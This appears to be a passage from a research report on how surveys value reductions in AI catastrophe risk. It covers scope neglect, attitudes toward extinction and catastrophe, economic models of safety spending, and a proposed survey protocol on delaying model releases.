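The scope elasticity is ln(1.5) ÷ ln(10), or about 0.18. Suppose a safety rule would lower the risk by 10 in 10,000 for a million people, preventing 1,000 deaths. The rule would be worth $1 billion at the first value and $150 million at the second. If it cost $500 million, the government's decision would depend on which group's answers it used.

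Hammitt and Graham (1999) reviewed contingent valuation studies of health risks and found that people usually offered more for a larger reduction in risk, but the increase was rarely close to proportional. The drinking-water survey in the table of elasticities is an extreme case. People offered $3.78 when the risk was 0.004 deaths a year per 1,000 people, and $15.23 when it was 2.43. Dividing payment by risk gives about $945,000 per death for the smaller risk and $6,300 for the larger one.

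Scope neglect makes the value of a statistical life look highest in surveys about the smallest risks. Those surveys are a poor basis for extrapolating to AI. A figure based on a 1 in 100,000 cut in risk may mainly reflect what people will pay for any safety measure, divided by a very small number.

Proportionality is a fair test of survey answers only when the changes in risk are small. At $10 million per statistical life, a cut of 4.5 percentage points in a person's own risk of death would be worth $450,000, which most people could not pay. Willingness to pay has to level off well before that, and the acceptable wait may also level off as it approaches a human lifetime. An elasticity below 1 for large cuts in catastrophe risk therefore does not prove scope neglect. Researchers would learn more by comparing small cuts, such as 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points, because neither money nor lifespan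 should limit those answers much.

### Visual aids and numeracy

People may fail to respond to a probability because they can't tell what it means. A difference between 1 and 2 in 10,000 is hard to picture, and both may register simply as "tiny". Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) tested whether pictures would help by asking Americans what they would pay for a reduction in their risk of dying. Different groups saw different cuts in risk, with one of three visual aids or none:

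| Visual aid | How it shows risk | Response to the size of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | Numbers only | No significant response |
| Linear scale | Equal distances for equal differences in risk | No clear improvement |
| Logarithmic scale | Equal distances for each tenfold difference | Larger payments for the larger cut |
| Array of dots | Coloured dots among many thousands | Payments consistent with proportionality |

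The linear scale crowds all small risks together at the bottom. The logarithmic scale spreads them out, and the dots let people see that one risk is twice another. This is the best evidence that some scope neglect comes from poor communication and that researchers can reduce it. But respondents may also take a picture as a sign that the researchers want them to attend to the numbers. Those who double their payment because they see twice as many dots have understood the arithmetic but may not have thought about how much the risk matters to them.

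Showing risks as dots has not always made people's willingness to pay proportional to the size of the risk reduction. Krupnick and colleagues (2002) used a grid to teach 930 people in Hamilton, Ontario, about probability, tested their understanding, and then asked separate groups what they would pay to cut their risk of death by 1 or 5 in 1,000 over ten years. People would pay significantly more for the larger cut, so the survey passed its external scope test. But they would pay only roughly 1.6 times as much for five times the reduction, an elasticity of about 0.3. The implied value of a statistical life was therefore about C$3.8 million for the smaller cut and C$1.2 million for the larger one.

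Risk ladders, which list risks from high to low beside familiar comparisons, can create biases of their own. Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) changed the range of a ladder so that the same risk appeared higher or lower on it, and people found the risk more threatening when it appeared higher. If an AI survey used a ladder running from plane crashes to a 5% chance of catastrophe, the 5% would sit at the top and look worse than it would on a ladder that ran up to 50%.

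Dot grids have a different problem when they show the risk of a catastrophe. In a grid about road deaths, 50 coloured dots among 1,000 can stand for 50 people who die. If the grid shows a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, the same dots stand for the 50 possible futures out of 1,000 in which the catastrophe happens. Someone who reads the dots as people will think the survey is about a disaster that kills one person in twenty. The researcher would have to explain what a dot means and check that respondents understood.

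Some respondents will struggle whatever picture a survey uses. Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001) found that 16% to 20% of a mostly well-educated sample got the simplest questions wrong, such as which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the largest risk. Numeracy also seems to affect valuations. Andersson and Svensson (2008) tested the cognitive ability of 200 Swedish students before asking what they would pay for safer bus travel. Higher scorers' answers were closer to proportional to the cut in risk.

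Researchers could keep only the respondents who pass a comprehension test, which would probably raise the measured elasticity. The remaining sample would be better at arithmetic than the public, and perhaps richer and better educated. Such people favoured safety less strongly in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, so dropping the respondents who fail could also lower the measured support for safety. Reporting results with and without those respondents would show how much the findings depend on excluding them.

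## Valuing catastrophes and extinction

The value of a small cut in one person's risk of death should be nearly proportional to the cut's size, so weak responses to size are easy to recognise as a problem. With catastrophes, the right response depends on what changes. A disaster can get worse because it kills more people, becomes more likely, causes many deaths at once, or leaves no survivors. The table's second column shows how someone who cared only about expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) would respond. The third column gives reasons for responding differently.

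| Change | If only expected deaths count | Reasons to respond differently |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster kills ten times as many people | Ten times as bad | Society may recover from the smaller disaster but not the larger one |
| The same disaster is ten times as likely | Ten times as bad | People cannot pay ten times as much once the sums approach their income |
| One accident kills 100 people, instead of 100 accidents killing one each | No difference | Mass death can wreck a community, but families who die together leave fewer bereaved |
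| A disaster kills everyone instead of 80% of people | 1.25 times as bad | Extinction also rules out all later generations |

### More deaths at the same probability

Psychic numbing is the fading of people's feelings as the number of victims grows. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, argues that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person often become indifferent to someone who is "one of many". Slovic therefore wants moral argument and international law, rather than feeling, to guide the response to genocide.

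This claim has a weaker and a stronger version, which have different consequences for a survey. In the weaker version, people value each extra life less than the one before, while in the stronger one, they value a group less than a single victim. *Pseudoinefficacy* (2015) describes both possibilities, suggesting that one life plus one life may be worth less than two lives, or even less than one. The evidence for the stronger version is mixed, since *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) did not find that charity appeals work better with one victim than with many.

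Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, found the weaker pattern in a small experiment. They asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of 12 projects to save people from floods. The table shows the average amounts for four of the British projects.

| People saved | Spending per person | Total spending |
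|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | £2,972 | about £14,900 |
| 32 | £721 | about £23,100 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | about £76,100 |

Across the whole range, the scope elasticity is about 0.19. The spending limit explains much of this, because even spending the full £100,000 on the largest project would have given an elasticity of only 0.22. But the limit doesn't explain the answers about small groups. Saving five people at the single-person rate would have cost about £66,000, and participants spent less than a quarter of that. They were also spending imaginary public money, so their own incomes can't have limited what they spent.

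While in a brain scanner, the same people read headlines about real groups whose lives had been at risk. Their brain responses weakened as the number of British lives at risk rose, but strengthened as the possible financial loss rose. This fits Slovic's account of fading emotion, although a weaker brain response doesn't show that people consider the deaths less important. The participants were aged 20 to 37, and nearly half would have voted Green, so the amounts are weak evidence about the British public as a whole.

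*Compassion Fade* (2014) describes a related finding by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) that people value saving a life less when the tragedy is larger. A safeguard that would save a million people might therefore seem less worthwhile in a disaster that threatened billions than in one that threatened two million.

Numbing is hard to defend as a reasonable response to catastrophe. At an elasticity of 0.19, a disaster that killed a billion people would seem less than four times as bad as one that killed a million. The best reason to depart from proportionality is that very large disasters may destroy the institutions survivors need, which would make each extra death count for more.

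### A higher probability of the same disaster

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% among 185 Americans and 40% among 143 Chinese respondents. Their median estimates of the actual risk were 5% and 15%.

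In a further experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. If expected deaths are what matter, 9.5% is still at least 760 times too high. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so even someone who would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain should set the threshold for extinction at 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%.

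People might have other reasons for a high threshold, such as doubts about whether governments can lower the risk. But the lower threshold also had no significant effect on how participants would divide resources between preventing extinction and needs such as healthcare and education.

Training didn't help either. Another group of Americans spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, and 85% of them solved at least two of three practice problems. The trained group's median estimate of the extinction risk was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training, yet the two groups gave extinction nearly identical priority. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, though participants may also have failed to apply the training.

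The answers depended much more on whether people had to compare extinction with other issues. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. A separate sample ranked eight issues and put reducing extinction risk sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. As with embedding, a survey that asks about AI alone will probably produce higher values than one that mentions competing needs.

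### One large accident or many small ones

Regulators have often assumed that the public especially dislikes accidents that kill many people at once. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rarer, severe ones, even when the small ones did more harm in total. Some European countries limit how often accidents of each size may happen, and some of these limits require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be more than ten times as rare.

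Most of the survey evidence goes against catastrophe aversion. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines this as a preference for the risk with the less spread-out range of possible death tolls when two risks have the same expected number of deaths. Of the 19 results the paper lists, 13 showed the opposite preference, three showed catastrophe aversion and three were mixed.

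Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Slovic and colleagues (1984) asked several hundred students whether to reduce accidents that killed one person or accidents that killed 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.

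Some of the 13 results have little to do with catastrophe. In a study by Keller and Sarin, 53 people decided how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a 5% risk and the other half a 15% risk. All but one person chose equal risks. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe because equal risks produce a wider spread of possible death tolls, but the standard deviation is only 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96. The participants' views on which option was fairer almost perfectly matched their choices, so they were probably choosing based on fairness.

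The type of hazard also matters. In a choice experiment on road accidents, Rheinberger (2010) estimated that the harm of an accident grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84. By this estimate, an accident that killed six people would be as bad as about 4.5 accidents that killed one each. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found the opposite tendency for nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths, where people paid attention to the death toll rather than the probability.

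An AI catastrophe is more like the nuclear accident, since people would dread it and could do little to protect themselves. Most of the other studies concerned fewer than 1,000 people. Applying the formula for road accidents to eight billion deaths would make extinction only as bad as about 210 million separate deaths, but a survey about accidents that killed at most six people can't support that conclusion.

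Better surveys would still leave an ethical disagreement about catastrophes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die. In a second case, the toss decides which one of them dies. Each person has a 50% chance of survival in both cases, and the expected number of deaths is one. The first case is more catastrophic because both people may die, but it is also more equal because they share the same fate. Rheinberger and Treich point out that someone who dislikes unequal outcomes will prefer the first case. A wish to avoid catastrophes can therefore conflict with a wish for fairness.

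A one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths has the same expected toll as 200 certain deaths. Standard cost-benefit analysis treats the two as equally bad, because it multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that this is wrong for the largest disasters. He thinks the small chance of catastrophe deserves priority, since losing about two-thirds of the US population would do more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people. His argument is a good reason for a government to give extra weight to catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that the public already does.

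### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to separate concern about deaths from concern about humanity's future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted it for surveys of 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. One group considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. Those who chose the second difference considered extinction uniquely bad.

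Other groups answered the same question about zebras or about people becoming sterile, or read more about the future. The table shows how many in each group considered extinction uniquely bad.

| What respondents considered | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People killed | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras killed | 44% | 35% |
| People made sterile | 47% | 29%* |
| People killed, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
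| People killed, with a very long and happy future if anyone survives | 77% | 67% |

\* Not significantly different from the first row.

If only deaths matter, the majority in the first row answered correctly and were not neglecting size, because the difference between no deaths and 80% is four times as large as the difference between 80% and 100%. If future lives also count, their answer is a mistake, because the last 20% of deaths would matter far more than the first 80%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has offered 10¹⁶ as a conservative estimate of how many people could live in the future, which is more than a million times the present population.

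Schubert and colleagues argue that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term unless prompted to think about it. Coleman and colleagues asked people to rate possible reasons why extinction would be bad, and the loss of human progress and the duty to protect future generations were among the most strongly supported. People therefore seem to care about the future but often don't take it into account without a prompt.

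The prompted answers aren't necessarily the correct ones. The reminder was only that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. The happy future, however, was an assumption. It had no war, crime or sadness, and people who expect a worse future have less reason to regret its loss. Without any prompt, 24 of 28 people committed to reducing existential risk considered extinction uniquely bad. Those who work on the problem may therefore be thinking of a different loss than most of the people they survey.

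An AI survey may therefore get nearly the same answers whether it says "kills most people" or "kills everyone", unless respondents also read about the future. Some people also don't regard extinction as bad. In Coleman and colleagues' two American samples, about a quarter of respondents called it neither good nor bad, and about 7% called it good.

### Where money measures break down

A person can pay no more than they own to avoid a risk, but could demand any amount to accept one. The two amounts should be close for small risks and diverge as the risk grows. As an illustration, someone with 40 years left who spends $56,000 a year and has a value of statistical life of $10 million values each year of life at about 4.46 times a year's spending ($10 million ÷ 40 ÷ $56,000).

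Suppose also that well-being rises with spending but never passes an upper limit:

well-being per year = 5.46 − 1/c,

where c is yearly spending as a multiple of its present level. At present c is 1, so well-being is 4.46. This is the form that Jones uses in his model of spending on AI risk. The table shows how much of their yearly spending the person would give up for life to avoid an immediate risk of death, and how much extra they would need for life to accept it. The second column simply multiplies the risk by $10 million and spreads the sum over 40 years.

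| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Would give up to avoid it | Would need to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.7% more |
| 10% | 45% | 31% | 98% more |
| 15% | 67% | 40% | 371% more |
| 20% | 89% | 47% | No amount is enough |

At 1% all three figures are close, so multiplying by the value of a statistical life works reasonably well, but at 10% it is misleading. Above about 18%, no amount of money would compensate the person, because even unlimited spending could raise well-being only from 4.46 to 5.46. Survey respondents asked for their willingness to accept would then have no finite answer to give, and the average across them would be meaningless.

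Such a limit depends on the assumption that well-being has an upper limit. If well-being rose with the logarithm of spending instead, the person would accept even a 50% risk of death in exchange for about 87 times their present spending. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find the same dependence in a model of AI and economic growth. Unless well-being could rise without limit, a planner acting for humanity might refuse to develop transformative AI if some risk of extinction remained. AI could also compensate people by lowering death rates. In an earlier model of when to stop AI progress, Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, finds that this benefit can make fairly large risks worth taking.

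These calculations cover only a person's own death. To value human extinction, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner multiplied $28 million per life by a future population of 12 billion and got $336 quadrillion. That is roughly 3,000 times what the world produces in a year, so it can't be an amount anyone would pay.

Calling the loss infinite causes a different problem, because even the smallest chance of extinction would then outweigh any finite benefit. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, discusses attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for fear that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. He argues that the usual legal test for halting an activity begins to fail when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. Similarly, a single survey respondent who treats extinction as infinitely bad would make the average trade-off rate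 infinite, whatever the other respondents answered.

### Values from economic models

Economists can avoid asking people about catastrophe by starting from the values that governments already use for everyday risks. Jones multiplies a 1% risk of death by $10 million per life, which values avoiding that risk at $100,000 per person. This is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States, about $85,000, but the payment could be spread over many years. If the danger lay within the next two decades, the payment would be roughly 5% of GDP a year.

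That is the value of removing the whole risk, but how much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main example, half of the 1% risk is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. In the model, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best spending level averages 8.1% of GDP, though in a third of them it is best to spend nothing.

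These percentages are difficult to reconcile with the $10 million value. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equations appear to include the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years of costs, even the first dollar spent in the main example would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. The $100,000 figure is unaffected, but it doesn't justify spending on that scale unless the money reduces risk much more effectively than the model assumes.

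Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, do assume more effective spending. They consider a set of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including AI safety research and better detection of new diseases. They estimate that the measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value of this reduction follows in four steps:

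1. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least five billion of fewer than nine billion people. A cut of 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
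4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it by 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The measures therefore pass the test, and would still pass if they lowered the risk by only 0.062 percentage points. The benefit is still about $517 billion if only Americans alive today are counted. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

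Shulman and Thornley's use of the value of a statistical life is reasonably safe. Researchers often measure it on risks of about 1 in 10,000, and a cut of 0.055 percentage points is 5.5 in 10,000. Their assumption that the measures would work is weaker. In Jones's main example, spending $400 billion would lower each American's risk by only about 0.005 points, so Shulman and Thornley assume that money is about eleven times as effective. They defend the 0.1 points as a low bar, but it is their judgement rather than a measurement. Surveying the public wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the measures would achieve, not what people value.

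The survey evidence gives no clear value for safety to compare with these models' estimates. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans what share of global income should go to reducing the risk of extinction, and the median answer was 11%, which looks close to Jones's percentages. But respondents had also estimated that the world already spends 2%, and some may have simply named a figure that seemed suitably larger. Extinction also ranked low beside healthcare and poverty, which is another reason not to treat 11% as a budget people would vote for.

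Shulman and Thornley argue that their approach would be acceptable in a democracy because it rests largely on what citizens would pay for their own safety. A policy that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would impose heavy taxes and, they believe, soon lose public support. The unprompted answers collected by Schubert and colleagues suggest that Shulman and Thornley are right about most people's first reaction. Shulman and Thornley would still have governments spend as much as people today are willing to pay on some projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. A survey could help to estimate that amount, though the answers would probably depend on how much respondents had read about the future.

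### From a large cut in risk to a small one

Surveys about AI catastrophe usually describe large changes in risk because respondents can understand them more easily. Most actual decisions would change the risk much less. Suppose a survey finds that people would wait up to 20 years to lower the risk of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points, and a government wants to know how long they would wait for a cut of 0.1 points. The new cut is one forty-fifth of the size, so the answer is

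20 years × (1/45)^elasticity.

| Scope elasticity | Longest wait for a cut of 0.1 points | Implied years per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 months | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 11 months | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 years | 30 |
| 0.2 | 9.3 years | 93 |
| 0 | 20 years | 200 |

An elasticity of 0.2 gives an answer 21 times as large as an elasticity of 1, which assumes proportionality. A two-year delay that lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be far too long at an elasticity of 1 but easily acceptable at 0.2. The original survey can't show which elasticity is right, because it measured responses to only one size of risk reduction.

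An elasticity below 1 could reflect a real preference if each further year of waiting were harder to bear than the last. If people value every point of risk reduction equally, an elasticity of 0.5 means that the total burden of waiting grows with the square of the wait, so the twentieth year is about twice as hard to bear as the tenth. Someone hoping for a medical treatment while growing older might well feel that way. At an elasticity of 0.2, the total burden grows with the fifth power of the wait, and the twentieth year is about 16 times as hard to bear as the tenth. Few people are likely to feel that way, so an elasticity that low more probably comes from scope neglect.

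The problem with a low elasticity is even clearer for very short delays. At the proportional rate, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.026 percentage points, or 2.6 in 10,000. With an elasticity of 0.2, the formula predicts that people would accept the same delay for a cut of less than one in a trillion. Nobody could tell such a small change from no change, so the formula can't hold over that range. To find out how long people would wait for a cut of 0.1 percentage points, researchers would have to ask about cuts close to that size.

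## A survey protocol for AI risk trade-offs

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make developers wait a year before releasing any model more capable than those already on the market, so that outside testers can look for dangers. A careful survey could show how many people support this rule and whether their support depends on how much danger it removes. Estimating a trade-off rate would take more questions and assumptions.

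The best general standard is the guidance by Johnston and colleagues, which makes 23 recommendations. The table separates advice they consider well supported from questions they leave to researchers' judgement.

| Subject | Well supported | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Question format | One yes-or-no choice works best for a public good | When extra questions are worth the weaker incentive to answer honestly |
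| Payment | Make it compulsory | Which tax or price to use |
| Pretesting | Hold focus groups or interviews, and run a pilot where feasible | How many of each a given survey needs |
| Risk | State it in terms people understand | Which picture or tutorial works best |
| Overstated values | Make the answers matter to a real decision | Whether combining other remedies helps |
| Protest answers | Ask people why they refused, and test how much these answers affect the results | Which answers to exclude |
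| Validity | Use several tests | Whether failing a particular test invalidates a survey |

### Fixing the decision and its costs

The rule in the survey should match the one the government is considering. Respondents need to know which models it covers, what happens if the testers find a danger, and what other countries will do. A national rule can't stop a foreign developer from releasing a similar model abroad, so respondents should also know that the survey's risk figures already allow for this.

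Everyone would wait a year for whatever the model offers, but a patient hoping for a new drug would lose more than someone who never uses AI. The survey should describe these losses as concretely as the gain in safety. If households had to pay for the testing, the survey should also state the charge. Here developers pay, so adding an imaginary tax would make the question about a different law. But without a charge, people who don't want the new model lose nothing by supporting the delay. The survey therefore needs a comparison group who read that the delay would not change the risk. Support in that group shows how many people want the delay for other reasons.

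Researchers should invite people at randomly chosen addresses and let them answer online. Opt-in panels are cheaper, but Johnston and colleagues warn that their members may differ from the public in ways nobody has measured. They also note that a low response rate is a poor indicator of bias. A larger worry is that people alarmed by AI may be more willing to reply. Inviting people to a survey about "new technology" would be truthful and might reduce this problem. Comparing early replies with late ones would give a rough check on it.

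### Interviews and a pilot

Johnston and colleagues suggest at least four to six focus groups for most surveys, and more for unfamiliar subjects, which would include AI catastrophe. Group discussions show researchers what words people use and what they want to know. One-to-one interviews are better for finding misunderstandings that people might hide from a group.

*Preoperative information needs and preferences of refractive surgery patients* shows how researchers can choose the attributes for a choice experiment. The researchers found ten possible attributes in the literature, and interviews with 12 people raised the number to 11. They kept seven after consulting ten experts and asking 71 people to rank the attributes by importance. A ranking can help shorten the list, but popularity shouldn't be the only criterion. For example, few members of the public may mention foreign developers,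 even though a government could hardly ignore them.

Language models may help analyze the transcripts. *Advancing the science of qualitative patient preference assessment using large language models* (Grover, Krebs and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model on finding themes in focus-group discussions about patients' preferences. Researchers should still read the transcripts themselves, because one puzzled remark can reveal a flaw in the questionnaire that a list of themes would miss.

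A pilot with perhaps 200 people would then provide rough estimates for choosing the final risk levels and sample size. Pretesting can make the questions clear, but people who understand them may still have no settled preference.

### Describing and teaching the risk

The survey needs one definition of catastrophe, such as an event caused by AI that kills at least one in ten people worldwide. It also needs a baseline risk, here 4%, or 40 in 1,000. Presenting this figure as an established fact would be deceptive, so researchers should tell respondents that nobody knows the true figure and that the survey uses 4% to learn how people choose.

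For both packages, the survey should give the risk of catastrophe within twenty years of release. If it instead gave the risk by a fixed calendar year, twenty years from now, a one-year delay would lower the risk even if the testers achieved nothing, because the model would be in use for 19 years instead of 20. If the 4% risk were spread evenly over the twenty years, the reduction would be 0.2 percentage points.

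Respondents could practise on a familiar risk, using a grid of dots, before they see the AI figures. In a short test, researchers could ask whether 38 in 1,000 is more or less than 20 in 1,000, and explain further to anyone who gets it wrong. Researchers should keep these people in the sample and report the results with and without them.

The survey should also ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is if the model comes out now and if it comes out after a year of testing. The difference is the effect they actually expect from the delay. Asking before the vote may make the survey's 4% harder to accept, but people who have just voted for the delay may name a high risk to justify their vote. Asking half the sample before the vote and half after would show how much the order matters, though not which answers are more accurate.

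### The vote and the later tasks

One group would see these two packages:

| | No new rule | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| When people can use the model | Now | In one year |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe within twenty years of release | 40 in 1,000 | 20 in 1,000 |
| Outside testing | The developer decides | Required |

Three other groups would see a risk of 30, 38 or 40 in 1,000 with the delay, so across the four groups the rule removes 2, 1, 0.2 or 0 percentage points of risk. This is an external scope test that includes a reduction as small as a real decision might produce.

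The status quo option is "no new rule," and researchers should tell respondents that the rule takes effect if a majority votes for it. Johnston and colleagues cite a study in which people stated higher values when they weren't told how their answers would lead to a decision. But the wording must be honest. If the government has promised only to consider the results, researchers can ask how people would vote in a referendum but can't present the survey as one.

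After the vote, each person could answer six more tasks, with delays from three months to ten years and different levels of risk. Researchers need this variation to estimate a trade-off rate. Johnston and colleagues suggest also analysing the first answer alone, since no earlier task can have influenced it, but note that later answers may be better if people learn as they go. If the first vote and the later tasks imply very different rates, researchers should report both.

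### How many people to ask

The sample size depends on the smallest difference the survey needs to detect. Suppose 60% support the delay in one version and 70% in another. The usual formula for the number of people per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Here

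n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353.

About 350 people per version are therefore enough to tell 60% from 70%. Whether they are enough for the scope test depends on how strongly support responds to risk. In the worked example, where people would wait five years per percentage point, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Risk removed in the two versions | Predicted support for the delay | People needed per version |
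|---|---|---|
| None and 2 points | 48% and 67% | 100 |
| None and 1 point | 48% and 58% | 390 |
| 1 point and 2 points | 58% and 67% | 420 |
| None and 0.2 points | 48% and 50% | 9,800 |

The last row is the most troubling, because real decisions about AI are likely to involve small changes in risk. A survey of ordinary size could estimate support for a delay that reduces risk by 0.2 points, but it couldn't show that people were responding to that reduction. A larger sample would help, as would people choosing less randomly than in the worked example, but rewording can't make a small effect on votes easy to detect.

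Weighting the sample to match the population also makes the estimates less precise. If it raises their variance by 30%, each version needs about 550 people instead of 420. Four versions would then need about 2,200 people, which a government could afford. The main test should compare the 1-point and 2-point versions, with the other comparisons as supporting evidence.

Even a sample this size would be too small to distinguish a weak response to risk from no response. If value grew with an elasticity of 0.2, support would rise only from 58% to 59% between the two versions, and the survey would almost certainly not detect the difference. A government would reach much the same conclusion in either case, since neither result would justify a constant rate per percentage point.

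### Checking the answers

One later task should include a dominated option, a package that is worse in some respect and better in none. For example, both packages could have the same delay and the same testing, with a risk of 20 in 1,000 in one and 30 in 1,000 in the other. The delays should be equal because someone who doesn't want advanced AI might sensibly choose a longer delay even with a higher risk.

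If 5% choose the higher risk, perhaps 10% of the sample are answering at random, since half of the people who guess would pick the better package by luck. Researchers shouldn't simply delete the 5%. Johnston and colleagues warn that there are no objective criteria for such exclusions and that the remaining sample may no longer represent the public. Choosing the lower risk is also weak evidence of understanding, because a person can see that 20 is less than 30 without grasping either risk.

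A repeated task, with the two packages in swapped positions, measures something different. In the worked example, 58% choose the delay when it removes 1 point of risk. If every respondent had the same 58% chance of choosing it each time, the share giving the same answer twice would be

0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 51%.

If 85% gave the same answer, much of what the model treats as random would be stable differences between people. But some would remember their first answer, so researchers should also survey about 500 respondents again after a month. Total support could stay at 58% even if many people changed their minds, as long as equal numbers moved in each direction. The retest studies that Johnston and colleagues cite didn't concern AI catastrophe. The new retest should also ask what people have heard about AI since the first survey.

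After the vote, people should say how certain they are and whether they expect the government to take the results seriously. Researchers can use these answers to interpret the vote, but shouldn't use them to correct it mechanically. They could also ask why people voted as they did, whether they accepted the stated risks, and whether they thought other countries would act.

### More time and discussion

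People answering a questionnaire have perhaps half an hour to consider something most have never thought about. Several experiments have tested whether more time changes their answers. In Nigeria, Whittington and colleagues (1992) found that people who had time to think offered less for better water services than those who answered at once. Cook and colleagues (2007) gave some respondents in Hue, Vietnam, a night to think about what they would pay for vaccines. These respondents also offered less, and they made fewer choices that contradicted one another. Their greater consistency is better evidence that time improves answers than their lower offers are, since a lower value could be either more or less accurate.

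Valuation workshops add discussion to a survey. Macmillan and colleagues (2002) held two meetings a week apart about protecting wild geese in Scotland, and participants could talk to their families in between. The participants were willing to pay much less than people in ordinary interviews. A workshop about AI might instead raise willingness to pay if participants became more worried as they learned about the risk.

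In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers questions, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts, then answers again. List and colleagues (2013) studied several such polls and found that deliberation often increased the share of participants who ranked the options as if they lay along a single line, for example from least to most restrictive, even if they disagreed about the best point on it. This makes it less likely that majorities will prefer a ban to a delay, a delay to no rule, and no rule to a ban. The effect was strongest on issues the public knew little about, which is encouraging for AI. But people who rank options this way may still give the wrong weight to a small probability.

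Public deliberation about AI has mostly concerned how systems should behave. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) ran two five-day citizens' juries in Britain, with 18 people each, on whether it matters more that AI is accurate or that it can explain its decisions. The jurors favoured accuracy in health care, but in other settings they valued explanations at least as much. In 2023, Stanford University researchers held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots for Meta, with about 1,500 people from four countries. Participants viewed AI somewhat more favourably afterwards. They did not consider whether to delay a model.

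The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise with a more direct link to a developer, because OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about making AI safe, and they could add their own. Participants wrote all five of the most popular statements, which suggests that researchers should ask the public before writing the options.

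The exercise also shows how organisers can limit the result. They removed statements they couldn't act on, including one saying that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all. In a survey about delay, removing such statements would exclude some of the rule's likely supporters. Only six people joined the later discussion with OpenAI, and the organisers chose them from the first volunteers who were interested and available. This group couldn't represent the US population, even though the 1,000 participants matched it on age, sex, income and region.

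Even with random selection, a jury is a small sample. If 18 jurors split evenly, the margin of error in estimating public support is about 23 percentage points either way. People who can give up five days may also differ from those who can't. Juries therefore can't measure public support, but they are useful for finding arguments and conditions that a questionnaire has missed.

Researchers could combine deliberation with the retest. A random half of the people they contact again would first read balanced material and join an online discussion, while the other half would answer again without doing either. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of deliberation from ordinary changes of mind. If deliberation made answers more sensitive to the size of the risk, that would be an improvement. If it only raised or lowered support for the delay, the new figure wouldn't necessarily be better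 than the old one, and the speakers or reading material might have caused the shift.

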